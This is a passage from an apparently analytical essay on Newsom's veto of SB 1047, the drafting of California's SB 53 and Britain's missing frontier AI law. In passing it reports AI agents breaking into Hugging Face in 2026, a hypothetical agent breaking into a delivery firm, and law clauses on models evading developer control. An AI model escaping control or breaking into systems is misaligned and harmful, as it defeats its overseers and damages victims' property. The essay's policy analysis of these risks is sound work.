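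### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He began his message by praising other bills about current risks, including misinformation, deepfakes and threats to privacy. He later said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks".

Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost and ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". That standard, like Britain's policy of regulating at the point of use, would miss a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, a danger he didn't mention.

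The veto is the most likely case of talk about content changing a catastrophe law. Lofgren had written that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same seven words about the work of the US AI Safety Institute. Her letter was addressed to Wiener, but members of Congress had also written to Newsom on 15 August, according to a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). His office may have borrowed the phrase from Lofgren, or both may have taken it from somewhere else.

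But Newsom didn't claim that the deepfake laws had dealt with catastrophe. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected OpenAI's main argument by saying that a California-only approach might well be justified. He also objected that small models could be as dangerous as large ones and that the bill lacked a basis in evidence, and neither objection depended on deepfakes.

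They might also have been a respectable way to give the industry what it wanted. We can't tell from the message which reason mattered most to him.

### How loss of control survived in SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on future laws. One of its leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of SB 1047. If objections to that bill had come mainly from a refusal to think about catastrophe, Li's group would probably have left the subject out of its advice.

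The substituted answers didn't shape those laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among risks with "unclear but growing evidence". Wiener's office and the sponsors of his next bill, SB 53, both cited this passage, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). Wiener also told KQED that he had crafted the bill to align with the report's findings (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

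The report can't fully explain the law, because its final version came out on 17 June 2025. By 27 March, SB 53 already covered a model "evading the control of its developer or user", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The experts had released a draft in March, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), and it might have influenced Wiener. But he had already amended the bill on 27 February, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If the February text contained the clause, the draft is unlikely to be its source.

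The table follows both bills. The June 2024 and July 2025 rows include the amendments that the Assembly's privacy committee proposed at the time.

| Version | How it covered loss of control | Ability to shut a model down | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Great damage by a model committing crimes on its own | Required unless the developer could show the model was safe | Where appropriate |
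| SB 1047, June 2024 | Serious or violent crimes by the model, with a broader test for release | Required | From 2028 |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | A wider range of crimes with limited human oversight | Required | Yearly from 2026 |
| SB 53, March 2025 | Crimes with limited human intervention, or evading control | Not in the bill | Not in the bill |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Much the same, with reports if loss of control hurt people or damaged property | Developers had to say whether they had it | From 2030 |
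| SB 53, September 2025 | Much the same, with reports if loss of control killed or injured someone | Not required | Not required |

All six versions covered some form of loss of control, but the duties changed a great deal. The March 2025 version of SB 53 protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster, but did not require safety plans. Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports that summer, after the experts had finished their work.

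The change to incident reports affects whether a developer would have to report the hypothetical agent that broke into a delivery firm and caused $2 million in repairs. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the July 2025 text covered loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", so the developer would probably have had to report the break-in. The law California enacted would require a report only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a particular way.

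This is the closest California came to dropping loss of control, so it deserves some suspicion. But lawmakers narrowed the misuse provisions at the same time. The July text required a report whenever somebody stole a model's weights, whereas the final law requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. The July text also covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final definition of catastrophic risk leaves out attacks in which a hacker directs the model throughout.

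Lawmakers dropped human-directed hacking from the bill and kept the clause on evading control. They would probably have done the reverse if companies had persuaded them to think about misuse instead of loss of control.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave a simpler explanation in September, saying the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers also removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Most of the listed opponents were business and technology groups. The committee didn't say which opponents had asked for which changes.

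SB 53 has a lot in common with Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Companies write their own plans, no new agency judges those plans, and developers have 15 days to report most incidents, compared with 72 hours in the June 2024 version of SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its earlier letter may have influenced the bill. But the company had always accepted that autonomous AI could be dangerous, so any influence was on how much the law demanded.

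Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media, supported SB 53, as did a children's advocacy institute, several unions, and groups that worry about extinction. Their support also makes it harder to argue that focusing on children or present harms draws attention away from catastrophe.

### Britain's missing frontier law

In December 2023 the Conservative Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament. She said that no country yet fully understood the risks, that hasty rules could stifle innovation, and that a law takes about a year to pass while new models were due within six months. The transcript is in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

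The government had earlier said it expected to legally require existing regulators to take account of its AI principles. The committee's chair asked why it couldn't do that with a one-clause bill. Donelan thought it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just that aspect of AI, but she accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to go further, with binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The same sentence promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. After Labour won, the King's Speech in July 2024 said that the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but the government's list of planned bills didn't include an AI bill.

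In 2025 Parliament acted on one half of the manifesto sentence by making it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent, but the government produced no bill for the other half, on frontier AI. In a Commons debate that December, Dame Chi Onwurah said the new Technology Secretary had promised legislation where it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill. A month later peers were still complaining that the government hadn't even published a consultation. By May 2026 ministers had taken powers to bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

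Ministers in the Lords gave their answers about online safety in January 2026, about 18 months after the King's Speech, so those answers can't have started the delay. They could still have prolonged it by giving ministers something to say.

British governments also gave different reasons for not passing a law. Donelan wanted to understand the risks first. She was comparing Britain with the EU, not talking about chatbots. Labour ministers later said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. Since the reasons changed and there is still no law, they may not be what is delaying it.

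MPs contributed to the emphasis on present harms. Iqbal Mohamed, who called the December 2025 debate, said AI safety concerned the possibility that AI could directly harm or kill people, including by escaping human control, and he asked for an AI bill. Other MPs raised chatbots that gave dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, poor AI translation into sign language, and apps that make fake nude images. Mohamed himself discussed jobs, scams and electricity before he turned to human extinction. A minister could reasonably have concluded from the debate that MPs were mainly worried about present harms.

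After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel pressed for narrower rules. He had proposed a kill-switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill and planned a separate bill to ban developing superintelligence in Britain. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he said he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in backing a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In September a parliamentary committee was still asking for an AI bill.

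### Simpler explanations

Content harms have victims who can describe what happened to them, and the law often already treats the underlying conduct as a crime. This explains the British chatbot rules well. A minister could point to a sexualised image, identify the offence and extend an existing system run by Ofcom. A frontier law would need new thresholds, and probably new powers for a regulator, to prevent harm that nobody had yet suffered. The manifesto sentence supports this explanation, because the same party made both promises together and delivered the one with identifiable victims.

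Drafting a catastrophe law is also difficult. An early version of SB 1047 let developers avoid most of its duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous abilities. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could test a model that didn't exist yet. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. Still, California had a workable text within two years, and Britain could have borrowed from it, so the difficulty of drafting is a better explanation for a delay than for the lack of even a consultation.

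Public demand is harder to assess. British MPs had received emails about extinction as well as complaints about chatbots, but nobody has published a count that compares them. In California, SB 53 passed the Senate 37–0 in May 2025 and the Assembly 45–7 in September, so legislators evidently didn't think voters would punish them for acting on catastrophic risk.

Lobbying is a very plausible explanation for the weakening of SB 53, since the committee says the changes answered opponents' concerns. It might also explain Britain's delay, but showing that would require records of what companies asked ministers to do. The British government may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration, which disliked strict regulation of AI.

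Catastrophe seemed remote to many people in 2024, which made a law harder to pass but not impossible. Both Newsom and Donelan wanted better evidence before legislating. But California passed SB 53 when its own experts called the evidence "unclear", and before the break-ins of 2026.

How the two legislatures work may explain more than any of this. In California, one determined senator, helped by groups worried about extinction, could put a bill on the governor's desk twice. In Britain, the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so Mohamed and Sobel can ask for a law but have little chance of passing one without ministers' support.

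### How strong is the case in each place?

There is fairly strong evidence that substituted answers didn't decide which risks California's law covers. Loss of control appeared in all six versions in the table, and the late cuts to SB 53 narrowed its coverage of misuse as well. The sponsors relied on experts who had named that risk directly.

This doesn't prove that substituted answers are harmless. Few substituted answers could have misled California's lawmakers, because they enacted SB 53 in September 2025, before British ministers gave the answers described earlier, and most American witnesses had been either direct or vague. The New York and Illinois laws also name loss of control, but they borrow heavily from California's, so they add little independent evidence.

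The cause of the veto is less certain. Newsom's preference for addressing known risks may have helped block a stronger law that would by now require shutdown mechanisms and audits. But he and Lofgren openly argued for dealing with present harms, so this wasn't substitution, even if their argument was decisive. Advice from Newsom's staff and notes of his meetings with companies could show how much the argument mattered.

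In Britain, the dates are strong evidence that the answers about online safety didn't cause the original delay. Those answers plausibly helped ministers tolerate the delay, but there is no good evidence that a franker answer would have produced a bill. Peers and MPs repeatedly pointed out that the law was missing, without much effect.

Influence is also harder to trace in Britain because the government has published no frontier bill, so there are no drafts to compare. The most useful documents would be the unpublished consultation and officials' advice to ministers. If officials had advised that new chatbot rules would satisfy people asking for a frontier law, the case for influence would be much stronger.
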